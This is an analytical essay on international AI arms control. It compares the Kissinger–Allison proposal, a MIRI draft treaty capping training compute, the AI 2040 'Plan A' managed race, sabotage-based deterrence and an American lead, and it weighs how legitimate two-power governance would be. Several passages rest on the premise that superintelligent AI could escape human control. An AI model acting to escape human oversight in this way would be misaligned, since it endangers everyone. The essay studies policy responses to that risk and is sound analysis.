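Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison made an early case for AI arms control in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023. They knew the nuclear comparison was imperfect, since private companies were developing AI, software was harder to count than missiles, and the technology was moving too fast for lengthy negotiations. They still thought two rivals could recognise a common danger before it produced a disaster. They wanted Biden and Xi to start talks, with scientists from both countries advising them, and hoped for an international agency eventually.

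Biden and Xi agreed to hold such talks the following month. Kissinger and Allison were right that governments could begin talking without trusting each other, and a channel for warnings is useful on almost any view of AI. They said less about what either country should give up, and the official talks since then have hardly addressed that question.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, are much more specific. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that AI much smarter than people would probably escape human control. Their draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper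 limit. Anyone who owned chips with more combined power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Governments would also outlaw research that led towards superintelligence, and the halt might last for decades.

Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its lead and that no government is ready to sign. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is far greater than the risks governments tolerate from nuclear power. The sacrifices should seem reasonable to anyone who accepts that figure, but someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand will see mainly lost medicines and a great deal of policing.

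As diplomacy, the draft resembles the Baruch Plan more than SALT. It would require rivals to accept foreign inspectors and a powerful common authority while they still distrust each other, and the stronger country to give up its advantage. But Baruch asked Stalin to stop before he had a bomb, while the Americans kept theirs for a time. Under the draft, both countries would stop together, so Beijing would have less reason to suspect a trick.

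In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed a managed race, which it called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, publish all their AI research and let companies in many countries catch up. The two countries raise a common ceiling on AI abilities step by step, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, and build superintelligence only in 2040. China agrees partly because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

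Plan A is closer to Morgenthau's kind of bargain, because its planners assume that both sides will remain rivals and may cheat, and they prepare for the deal to fail. Each side could destroy the other's newest computing hardware, either by using a remote switch or by attacking the machines in a third country, where American ones would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. A government that broke the agreement would then lose much of the computing power it had hoped to use.

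The American side of the bargain is less convincing. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the scenario assumes a wise American president who makes only good decisions. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, which is fair, but Morgenthau would have asked what a president could tell voters after giving up a lead. The planned pause also lasts about five years, more than three times as long as the agreement holds in Gan's main example. Plan A's joint control of new chips might make an agreement last longer, and cheaper monitoring would help, but the two governments would need a good deal of both.

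### Threats and an American lead

Two other strategies would not require the great powers to agree. One relies on the threat of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in a 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, that a government that saw a rival approaching AI dominance could hack the rival's project or, as a last resort, bomb it. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try for dominance. The strategy does not require rivalry to end, and it could start to work before engineers have built any monitoring devices.

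It would be less stable than nuclear deterrence, though. A missile attack is easy to recognise, but intelligence officers would have to guess from stolen documents and electricity bills whether a training run was about to produce something decisive. A government that feared sabotage would also move its best computers underground, where they would be harder to inspect. If an attack did come, leaders would face the choice Morgenthau warned about, between public humiliation and an escalation they didn't want. Plan A also relies on a threat of mutual destruction, but it reduces this danger because both sides would agree beforehand on which machines were at risk.

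The other strategy is to keep the United States ahead. Its supporters can argue that a democracy should reach the most powerful technology first, and that with a strong lead Washington would not have to trust Beijing. Scher and Thiergart, who study treaties, accept part of this argument. They write that Washington could regulate the most advanced AI by domestic law alone, at least for a while, if strong export controls and very good security protected the American lead.

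A lead reduces the danger only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down or stop. In Gan's example, the United States leads and could stop alone for 12 months before its rival caught up, using the time for safety research. Doing so cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent, provided that the first country to finish can then protect everyone from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance is still 94 per cent. Scher and colleagues think the time available might really be only about six months. The AI Futures Project doubts that a winner would slow down at all, and so far American companies have mostly used their advantage to go faster.

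A lead and a bargain can still work together for a time. The leading country has more time to respond to cheating and has something to trade. Salib wants Washington to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual agreement to slow down. Beijing could avoid the penalty by accepting terms, so the threat would have the purpose that November's chip rule lacked. But it would work only if Washington would settle for less than permanent superiority.

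### Two powers and everyone else

Any of these bargains would bind countries that had no part in making it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The council can admit others, but the drafters want few governments to have a say over changes so that it can act quickly. The council would oversee worldwide limits on what people may train, how many chips they may keep together and what they may study. The coalition would sanction countries that refused to join and disrupt their projects if necessary. Plan A gives other countries little more influence, and Astral Codex Ten describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

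A scientist in Bangalore could therefore go to prison for an experiment that two foreign governments had forbidden, and Indian voters could not remove either government. Poles and Hungarians had similar reasons to object to spheres of influence. The inspection system would add to the danger, because a council that can see what every large data centre is doing could use the information against competitors or dissidents. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate power in this way.

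The drafters reply first that the United States and China are the countries able to build the most advanced AI. A rule that either rejected would protect nobody, and a council of fifty governments might still be debating a limit when new algorithms made it useless. Other countries would benefit too, since an AI that escaped human control would also threaten them. The two powers would have to obey the limits themselves, which improves on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exemption for the five nuclear powers.

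That is a good argument for letting the two countries start, but a weaker one for letting them govern indefinitely. Speed matters most when the council is adjusting a limit or answering a breach, and much less when governments are deciding whether to continue the arrangement. A wider group of countries could vote on that, and the shrinking response time in Gan's model is already a reason to review the arrangement every year or two. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, which would stop one power from using the inspectors as a weapon.

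Other countries would have leverage over a two-power bargain. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the two powers need others to comply. They also need the cooperation of chip suppliers. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make much of the memory, and Taiwan manufactures most of the finished processors. The drafters expect to offer council seats to states with such leverage. The Netherlands and South Korea could probably have one, but Beijing would never sit on a council with Taiwan as a member state.
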